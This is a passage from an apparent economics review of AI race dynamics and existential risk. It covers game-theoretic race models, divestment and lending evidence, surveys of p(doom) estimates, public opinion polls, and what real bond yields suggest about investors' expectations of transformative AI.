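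The two firms stop together at 3.5 years because each sees at once when the other stops. If each learns of a stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and both may race until disaster. They always race to disaster if each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop.

Firms can also slow down temporarily, which is closer to the 2026 proposals to pace AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about their own profits. They assume that safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, below the firms' top speed, and that disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced technology gets ahead of safety knowledge.

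Suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10 percent a year, while its rival's lowers them by 7 percent. Safety knowledge advances at half the top speed, and the hazard rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety knowledge. If the hazard rate is below 1.5 percent a year, the firms race. If it is above 5 percent, they will not both race forever, because either one would gain by slowing down for a while even if the other did not. Between those rates, the firms may keep racing or may both keep to a slower pace. Each would prefer that both slow down, but neither wants to do so alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed.

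In this model, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so a pause by a firm that is already behind does not reduce the risk. The pause may even increase the risk, because the leader has less reason to wait for a rival that isn't catching up.

The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how the level of risk changes the kind of problem that two players face. The payoffs to one player are:

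| | Rival develops safely | Rival develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Develop safely | 59 | 5.4 |
| Develop unsafely, 20% risk of disaster | 97.3 | 54.4 |
| Develop unsafely, 60% risk of disaster | 48.6 | 27.2 |

At a 20 percent risk of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if both were safe. At 60 percent, each player does best by copying the other, so an agreement to be safe could hold if they trusted each other. The change from one game to the other comes at about 52 percent. However, the model assumes that a disaster takes away only the unsafe player's winnings. If it ruined both players, safety would never be the best reply to an unsafe rival, however high the risk.

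In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one laboratory's restraint might lower the risk. Three laboratories race through the same 18-month period as in his earlier model, with the same assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to that research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If a rule made all three almost stop, the chance would fall to 6 percent, so one laboratory acting alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would.

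Racing makes a laboratory demand more safety in return for waiting. Under a common rule, the laboratories would together accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but a laboratory in the race wants a reduction of 8.3 points. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing commercial leadership. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it adds.

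Competition also reduces the benefit of shifting investment to safety. In Gan's model, if every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories would race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to do little to slow the race. In that accord, six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

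These percentages depend on the assumed 75 percent and on how much arriving early helps a laboratory win the commercial prize. Gan sets the second value so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The percentages don't measure how strongly real companies would respond. The comparison between one laboratory and all three is more informative because both cases use the same assumptions.

Competition can speed up or delay a product's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments without bearing the expense themselves.

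The effect of transparency depends on what firms learn about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the chance of disaster with two fully hostile teams and μ = 1 rises from 50 percent to 67 percent when they learn everyone's capabilities, because a leader who can see a close rival cuts safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness usually helps, since a firm that knows its rival has slowed down can more safely do the same. Inspectors who could confirm that a laboratory had paused, without revealing how good its models were, would provide more of the benefit of transparency with less of the harm.

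### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

Developers often defend their work by saying that the technology will arrive with or without them, and governments argue that other countries will build it anyway. *Against Racing to AGI* quotes Aschenbrenner, whose work on growth and risk is discussed above, as writing that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. The argument has some historical support, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own.

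As a claim about safety, the argument depends on how the risk if a careful company stays in the race compares with the risk if it leaves. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the company stays. If it leaves, others build the technology anyway with probability q, and the chance of catastrophe is then 15 percent. Staying is safer if q is greater than 10/15, or about 67 percent. If the company's presence also makes its rivals hurry, and this raises the risk of staying from 10 to 14 percent, q would have to be above about 93 percent. A company that considers only whether others would build the technology therefore ignores its own effect on how fast they work.

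The argument works best for a developer that has a large lead and actually uses it for safety, like the strongest team in the table above. It is weak for a mid-ranked company. Developers can also easily believe that the argument applies to them. If five laboratories each think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. A developer can make its claim more credible by promising in advance to give up the race under stated conditions. OpenAI did this in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

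A company's withdrawal may delay the technology even if somebody else will eventually build it. As in the timing models, the question is then whether the delay is worth the lost benefits.

Critics also dispute the premises of the race between countries. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the United States and China are not in a race and that it wouldn't be worth running. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest because international cooperation would serve each country better. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* denies that the structure of the situation forces everyone to build. Judging by the game in the previous table, this last argument is stronger when the risk is high, because each side then does best to be careful as long as the other is. It is weaker if one side's disaster would ruin both, because being careful then doesn't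 protect a side from a reckless rival.

Mistaken beliefs can still produce an unnecessary race, because officials who expect a rival to race have the same reason to hurry whether or not they are right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Does it matter if investors sell?

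An investor is usually much easier to replace than a laboratory. When a pension fund sells its shares in an oil company, another investor buys them, so divestment can restrain the company only by lowering its share price enough to make new capital more expensive.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how large that effect should be. It depends on how much of the market's wealth belongs to investors who refuse to hold the shares, how large the targeted industry is, and how closely its shares move with the rest of the market. The remaining investors have to hold more of the unpopular shares than they otherwise would, and they demand a higher return for the extra risk. In a standard version of the calculation, the increase is

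A · σ² · (1 − ρ²) · w · f / (1 − f)

where f is the share of wealth that divests, w is the industry's share of the market, σ is the volatility of its shares and ρ is their correlation with other shares. A is the return investors demand per unit of risk. Take f = 10 percent, w = 5 percent, σ = 25 percent, ρ = 0.9 and A = 2.3. The industry's cost of capital then rises by 0.015 percentage points, which adds $1.5 million a year to the cost of a $10 billion project. Even if half of all wealth divested, the rise would be only 0.14 points.

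Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that existing ethical investment in the United States changes the cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. They also detected no change in the cost of capital of companies that joined or left an ethical share index. By their estimate, ethical investors would need more than 80 percent of all investable wealth to raise a company's cost of capital by one percentage point.

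A higher cost of capital might also lead a company to do more harm. Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, studied how large American companies' emissions changed between 2002 and 2020 as their cost of capital rose or fell. When it rose, dirty companies became dirtier, while clean companies hardly changed. A plausible reason is that a company short of cash keeps using its old equipment, which earns money now, and postpones cleaner equipment that would pay off later.

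The result matters because the average company in the dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much, relative to revenue, as the average company in the cleanest fifth. If two such companies had equal revenue, cutting the dirty one's emissions by 1 percent would do more good than eliminating the clean one's. By analogy, an AI company short of money might cut long-term safety research before it cut the next product. Nobody has tested this for AI, although it fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that in a race with few firms, fewer resources can increase the danger.

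*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with keeping them and voting. Suppose a company could spend $10 million to prevent $30 million of harm to others, and an investor owns one-millionth of the company. If it spends the money, she loses $10 and everyone else gains a net total of about $20 million. Even if she values a dollar for other people at only a millionth of a dollar for herself, their gain is worth $20 to her, so she votes in favour. Selling her shares, by contrast, prevents the harm only if enough others also sell to reduce the company's value by more than the $10 million cost.

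In a model that compares shareholder voting with selling shares, voting gives the best result for society whenever a majority of investors care even slightly about others. If most are purely selfish, the ethical minority is outvoted, and selling works better. Voting also works only when shares carry enough voting power to influence the company, and the founders of many technology companies have kept control.

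### Coal loans and medical implants

Withholding money can be effective when the company needs it soon and few others will supply it. Many coal companies depend on bank loans that they must regularly renew. Green and Vallee (2022), in *Can Finance Save the World?*, collected banks' policies to stop or limit lending to coal and compared coal companies whose existing lenders adopted strong policies with companies whose lenders did not. The affected companies ended up with about a quarter less debt than the others, which means they couldn't fully replace the lost loans. They also shrank, and their coal-fired power plants were more likely to close.

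Kacperczyk and Peydró (2022) found a similar effect on borrowing in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, which covers companies around the world. When banks committed to climate targets, their high-emission customers received less credit, cut their investment and shrank, but did not become noticeably greener.

Banks that promise to withhold money don't always do so. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses records of bank lending across Europe to compare banks that had made climate commitments with banks that had not. The two groups changed their lending in much the same way. The data rule out an extra reduction of more than 2.6 percent by the committed banks in lending to the industries they had targeted. The coal policies were probably more effective because they limited lending to a particular industry, while a general climate target leaves a bank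 more room to continue as before.

Like coal companies, AI companies need large amounts of new money, which gives their funders some influence. But unlike coal companies, they have many eager funders. Anthropic completed a record share sale despite its warnings about human extinction, so it could easily have replaced a few funds that refused to take part.

A supplier of something other than money may be harder to replace, as American makers of medical implants discovered in the early 1990s. Teflon-coated jaw implants made by Vitek often broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon and had far more money. DuPont had earned only a few cents from each implant. It won most of the cases but spent millions of dollars on its defence. At about the same time, suppliers of silicone faced mass lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont and other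 large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses these events as a natural experiment, comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suppliers' liability risk rose. Patenting in implants fell by 35 percent relative to the other devices. The suppliers' patenting of such materials did not fall significantly, since they could still sell the materials for other uses. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting suppliers from most such lawsuits.

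This is the clearest case here of one party's withdrawal reducing work on a technology, and it happened because few others made suitable materials. Such a withdrawal can also be indiscriminate. The suppliers had no reason to distinguish between a bad jaw implant and a good heart valve, because lawsuits over either could cost far more than the sales were worth. In the example that opened this section, liability instead deterred too little, because a company that stood to gain $10 billion could ignore nearly all of a $10 trillion loss. Holding every supplier fully liable might therefore stop useful, fairly safe products while failing to deter a company that could never pay for the catastrophe it risked.

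### Mission hedging

If selling shares does little to restrain an industry, a charity that opposes the industry might do more good by keeping them. Roth Tran (2017) makes this argument in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* and calls the strategy mission hedging. When the harmful industry grows, the charity has more work to do, and its shares provide more money to pay for that work.

Suppose a foundation that works on AI safety has $100 million. AI is equally likely to boom or to slump. AI shares will rise by 50 percent in a boom and fall by 50 percent in a slump, while a safe bond keeps its value. A dollar spent on safety does three times as much good in a boom, because there is more danger to reduce. Counting a dollar's effect in a slump as 1, in millions, the expected good is:

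Bonds: 0.5 × 100 × 3 + 0.5 × 100 × 1 = 200

AI shares: 0.5 × 150 × 3 + 0.5 × 50 × 1 = 250

The shares do 25 percent more good even though they earn nothing extra on average. Selling AI shares short, a bet that their price will fall, would leave the foundation with too little money when the danger was greatest.

The advantage disappears if money is less useful in a boom. Other donors may start giving, or companies may hire most of the safety researchers at salaries the foundation can't match. If a dollar did three times as much good in a slump instead, the expected good from the shares would be only 150. The foundation also has to receive its gains in time to spend them, so the strategy works better against a danger that grows over several years than one that arrives suddenly.

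Buying the shares may also help the industry a little, although Berk and van Binsbergen's results suggest that the effect is tiny for shares that already trade. An investor who funds a start-up before it has many other backers is much harder to replace, and has more reason to ask whether the technology should be funded.

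## Surveys and forecasts: how large people think the risk is

Every model so far takes the probability of catastrophe as an input, and most of the figures come from asking people. Jones, for instance, supports his case for safety spending with a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent.

### What researchers and forecasters answered

That survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, according to its *FAQ*. In one version of the question, participants gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapts the question, reports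 that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The rest received one of two variants at random. The median was also 5 percent for the variant limited to the next 100 years, and 10 percent for the one about humans' inability to control advanced AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, compared experts on the main threats to humanity with superforecasters, people who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The medians for all causes come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

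| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the AI rows are about 30 AI specialists, who gave a probability of extinction roughly eight times that of the 88 superforecasters. Months of debate hardly changed either group's estimates. Nobody could collect a prize after extinction, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer. This encourages careful thinking, but it can't correct an error that all the forecasters share.

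Some newer panels ask about much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as usual. The highest published mean was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons. But a catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, about 0.1 percent of annual world output, so these figures are not estimates of the probability of extinction. Only five risks stayed above 10 percent in a scenario with practical safety measures. This result may be more useful to investors, because it suggests that the experts expect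 spending on protection to reduce the risk.

People who already follow AI risk closely give much higher numbers. Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. At the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the audience's median estimate for the risk from AI alone was between 40 and 60 percent before the discussion.

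Individual estimates vary even more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from people who work or have worked at the leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01 percent. It also reports that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 points.

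*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers about the risk, using the AI Impacts wording. Their answer is weak evidence, since the models learned from texts that include the human estimates.

### Which estimates say go

Jones's planner refuses risks above about 2 percent if γ is 3 and above about 5 percent if γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff for γ = 2 is about 30 percent. Comparing the medians with these cutoffs gives the following decisions:

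| Who answered | Median | Cutoff 2% | Cutoff 5% | Cutoff 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Go | Go | Go |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | Stop | Go | Go |
| AI researchers, 2023, general wording | 5% | Stop | Borderline | Go |
| AI researchers, 2023, loss-of-control wording | 10% | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Harvard audience | about 50% | Stop | Stop | Stop |

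With the two lower cutoffs, the decision depends on which group's estimate the planner uses. The highest cutoff is above every group's estimate except the Harvard audience's, so someone who expects AI to halve the death rate could accept almost any of these estimates and still favour building it. Disagreement about the medical benefits can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the danger.

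The median may also be the wrong figure to use. If nine of ten experts put the risk at 1 percent and the tenth puts it at 60 percent, the median is 1 percent, but a planner who thinks each of them equally likely to be right should use the mean, 6.9 percent. By that reasoning, the AI Impacts result is 16.2 percent instead of 5, and the planner with γ = 2 stops. But a few careless answers of 90 percent would also raise the mean, which is a reason to prefer the median if the planner doubts that everyone took the question seriously.

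The planner also needs to know the risk if the technology is built, but most of these surveys measure the overall risk, which includes the chance that it never is. If the AI experts in the tournament saw only a 50 percent chance that anyone would build an AI capable of causing extinction by 2100, their 3 percent estimate would mean a 6 percent risk once it existed, enough to change the decision at the 5 percent cutoff. Forecasters also account for the precautions they expect, so a low estimate from someone who expects strict regulation is not an argument against regulating. Williams states his condition, and the Harvard question was about "unimpeded" AI development, but respondents to the other surveys may have assumed different policies.

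The best safety budget also depends heavily on which survey estimate is used. When Jones raises the average risk in his simulations from 1 to 5 percent, the average best level of safety spending rises from 8.1 to 20.7 percent of GDP. Both figures probably leave out most of the consumption people would give up.

### How the question and the respondents affect the answer

The two medians in the AI Impacts survey can't both be right. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet researchers were randomly assigned one of the two versions, and those who read about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Mentioning a specific route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

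Wording has changed answers about timing even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether they were asked about the full automation of labour or machines that could do most human jobs roughly as well as a typical person.

Small differences in a question can also change what it measures. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, one question asked how panellists would later judge AI's progress. The organisers first reported the answers as forecasts of the progress itself, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes a correction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round, which asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity from any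 source, and then about a catastrophe on that scale "directly caused by AI". Respondents may disagree about whether a nuclear war that began with an AI error would count.

People also find very small probabilities hard to express. Someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely may write 1 percent because it feels small, even if her actual belief is closer to 0.001 percent. In 80,000 Hours' *#200*, an interview with the tournament's co-author Ezra Karger, the interviewer raises the possibility that the estimates are inflated for this kind of reason. If the true belief behind a 5 percent answer were 0.5 percent, the risk would be low enough to go ahead under all three cutoffs.

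A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI and let them answer in their own words. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they were mostly thinking of things other than existential threats. This doesn't contradict the 5 percent median, since a researcher can believe there is a 1-in-20 chance of extinction and still name misinformation first because she sees it every day.

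Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, so the survey might overrepresent people who worry about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that attention to speculative disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the result, but it is also a reason not to rely on the exact figure, since researchers give it even when they have barely considered the question.

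### Does a good forecasting record help?

Superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to doubt that their 0.38 percent is more reliable than the experts' 3 percent, even though they earned their name by being accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

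Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 percent by September. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

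Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62 percent and AI scored 82 percent.

None of this settles who is right about extinction. For AI to kill everyone, someone has to build a sufficiently powerful system, the system has to do something lethal by design or by accident, and every defence has to fail. Benchmark forecasts concern only the first step. Suppose the superforecasters had given such a system a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain that it would arrive and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.38 to 0.95 percent. That is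 still less than a third of the AI experts' figure, so most of the disagreement must be about the later steps. Faster progress could widen the superforecasters' error by leaving less time for safety research, but that is also a judgement about safety, which the benchmark scores don't measure.

Skill at one kind of forecast often doesn't carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a well-known set of predictions about AI up to 2026 and finds that the technical ones mostly came true, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. Todd notes that most forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now. Expertise in building AI may not help much in judging its risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 AI experts, and about a tenth replied.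 Many of those who replied were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas in AI safety.

Waiting for the outcome won't soon help us tell which of the tournament's two estimates of AI extinction risk is more accurate. Suppose someone finds the estimates equally believable and spreads each risk evenly over the years to 2100. After ten years without extinction, her confidence in the lower estimate should rise from 50 percent to only 50.1 percent.

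### What the public wants and what it would give up

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent held this view, 8 percent thought AI was moving too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same overall share, 63 percent, in February. Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16 percent chose, and 2 percent said too slowly. In polls by YouGov (2026), 71 percent said too fast in early May, and majorities of both parties agreed on a similar question three weeks later.

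About two-thirds of Americans in a September poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. In a survey described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

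We can't infer a risk cutoff from these answers, because people can say that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated the importance of keeping AI under human control separately from the importance of promoting innovation, so they could ask for plenty of both. To learn what people would give up, a survey would have to ask whether they would accept, for example, a five-year delay in new medicines to cut the chance of extinction from 5 to 4 percent, and then vary the delay and the risk until their answers changed.

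Even those answers might not show how much people value their lives. If a woman would pay at most $500 to lower her own chance of dying from 5 to 4 percent, her answer would imply that she values her life at $50,000, when the usual figure is $10 million. She more likely doubts that the money would work, or hasn't grasped the difference between 4 and 5 percent.

Behaviour in a real emergency can differ greatly from what a model predicts. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during Covid-19, but a 2020 model by Jones and two colleagues implied that people would have given up 28 percent to avoid the pandemic. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because the 4 percent prevented only some of the deaths and nobody was offered complete safety. Jones doubts that 4 percent was the right amount.

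It can also be hard to tell from people's investments how large they think the risk is. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews while their companies kept building AI. They may expect medical gains large enough to justify the risk, they may think rivals would build AI anyway, or they may not take their own numbers literally.

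## AI in market prices: what bond yields and portfolios reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, unlike people who answer surveys. Economists trying to infer investors' beliefs about AI have mostly studied government bonds. Someone who lends to the US government for 30 years has to consider whether she will be alive to spend the repayment and how much she will need it.

### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

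*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the link between saving and real interest rates, described earlier, to look for signs that investors expect either extinction or very fast growth. Either expectation should make real rates high. The three economists first posted the argument in January 2023 and last revised it in June 2026.

The size of the effect follows from one person's choice. If she lends a dollar for a year at a real rate r, she gives up what a dollar is worth to her today, u′(c₀). Next year she gets e^r dollars, provided that humanity survives, which has a probability of e^(−δ). She also counts next year's wellbeing for less, because she is impatient at a rate ρ. She is content with her savings when the two sides are equal:

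u′(c₀) = e^(r − ρ − δ) · u′(c₁)

In the standard formula, u′(c) is c^(−γ). If consumption grows at a rate g, a dollar next year is worth e^(−γg) times as much to her as a dollar today, which gives

r = ρ + δ + γg

With γ = 2, the real interest rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of yearly extinction risk and by two for each extra point of growth.

Uncertainty about growth works in the other direction, because people save more when they might turn out poor. If growth has a variance of v, the formula becomes

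r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 2 percent, the last term is only 0.08 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 10 percent, it is 2 percentage points, enough to cancel the effect of an extra percentage point of growth.

The prospect of extinction and the prospect of unlimited abundance have the same effect on bond prices. Suppose a bond will pay $100 in ten years. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone first, the bond is worth 20 percent less. The same is true if there is instead a 20 percent chance that AI makes everyone so rich that another $100 means nothing to them. In both cases, the bond's annual yield rises by about 2.2 percentage points. We therefore can't tell from a high real interest rate whether investors are afraid or hopeful, although fear would be a reason to invest less in AI and hope a reason to invest more.

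Low rates are easier to interpret, since they are evidence against both beliefs. But they are strong evidence only against beliefs that something extreme will happen soon. The formula gives these increases in the real rate on a bond that matures at the end of each period:

| Chance of extinction | Increase in the real rate |
|---|---|
| 5% within 100 years | 0.05 points |
| 10% within 30 years | 0.35 points |
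| 10% within 10 years | 1.1 points |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.9 points |
| 70% within 3 years | 40 points |

The first row corresponds to the median answer of AI researchers about the next 100 years. No one could detect an effect that small, since the yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.185 points in just six trading days in November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). The last row corresponds to the estimate reported for Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation or slowdown. Investors don't expect that outcome, since two-year government bonds were paying 4.86 percent before inflation in early December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

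### Do interest rates follow growth in practice?

Older studies often found little connection between real interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues think this is partly because those studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They instead measure real rates directly, using bonds whose payments rise with prices. For a larger group of 89 countries, they use forecasters' predictions of inflation.

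When forecasters expected yearly growth over the next decade to be one percentage point higher, real rates were about 0.6 points higher on inflation-linked bonds and 0.2 points higher on ordinary bonds after subtracting expected inflation. When expected growth rose by one point over time, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, averaging 0.53. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates also tended to come before faster growth. However, these observations overlap heavily, and the American data, which begin in 1999, contain only two separate ten-year periods.

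The average of 0.53 is well below the 2 points that the formula gives with γ = 2. If it measures γ, it falls within the range of 0.3 to 0.8 that Lashkari derives from studies of the value of life. But noise in the data probably makes the estimate too low, and Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact figure. Even at 0.53, a jump in growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would raise real rates by about 15 points, though this extrapolates very far from countries whose growth differs by a few points. Expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates.

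There is no comparable evidence on extinction risk, because nobody has measured how it changed over time. The best available studies concern individuals' life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Extinction risk might have a stronger effect, since it also weakens the motive to save for one's children.

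Faster growth might not raise interest rates, for two reasons. The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become, and they will still have a reason to save. The same is true if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. Chow and colleagues accept both possibilities and note that extinction risk would raise rates in either case. A high real rate would then be a clearer sign that investors fear extinction.

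### From 1.6 percent to about 3 percent

At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared this with what the rate would be if investors shared a prominent forecast of AI progress. The forecast gave transformative AI a 2 percent chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3 percent a year through 2036 and 4 percent a year through 2052. They assumed that its arrival would have a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and would otherwise lead to economic growth of 30 percent a year. With γ = 1, the real rate would be 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if nobody expected transformative AI.

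Most of the three-point difference comes from the chance that AI arrives. On these forecasts, there is a 37 percent chance that it will not have arrived within 30 years, and a 30-year bond is worth much only in that case. To make up for losing 63 percent of its value, the bond has to pay about 3.3 points more each year. What happens after AI arrives has little effect on the rate, which would be 5.8 percent if everyone were certain to survive its arrival and 6.3 percent if everyone were certain to die.

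In the model, a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points to the real interest rate. The three economists concluded that investors considered such short timelines unlikely, and that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher rates. Their model overestimated the real rate even without AI, so the difference between its predictions with and without AI is more informative than either prediction alone.

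Real rates have risen considerably since then. In an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The 30-year rate was about 2.95 percent on September 24 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026), and the 10-year real rate was 2.91 percent on December 2 (EconoTimes).

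In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points to yields, and a 45 percent chance adds 3. If AI explained the entire rise in yields since 2022, about 1.35 points, the model would imply that investors now see a little more than a 20 percent chance.

AI probably explains much less than that. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and consider inflation and government deficits more important. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February has been in real rates, so inflation can't explain all of it. If ING's share applied to the whole period since 2022, AI would account for less than 0.3 points, compared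 with the 0.5 points that even a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add.

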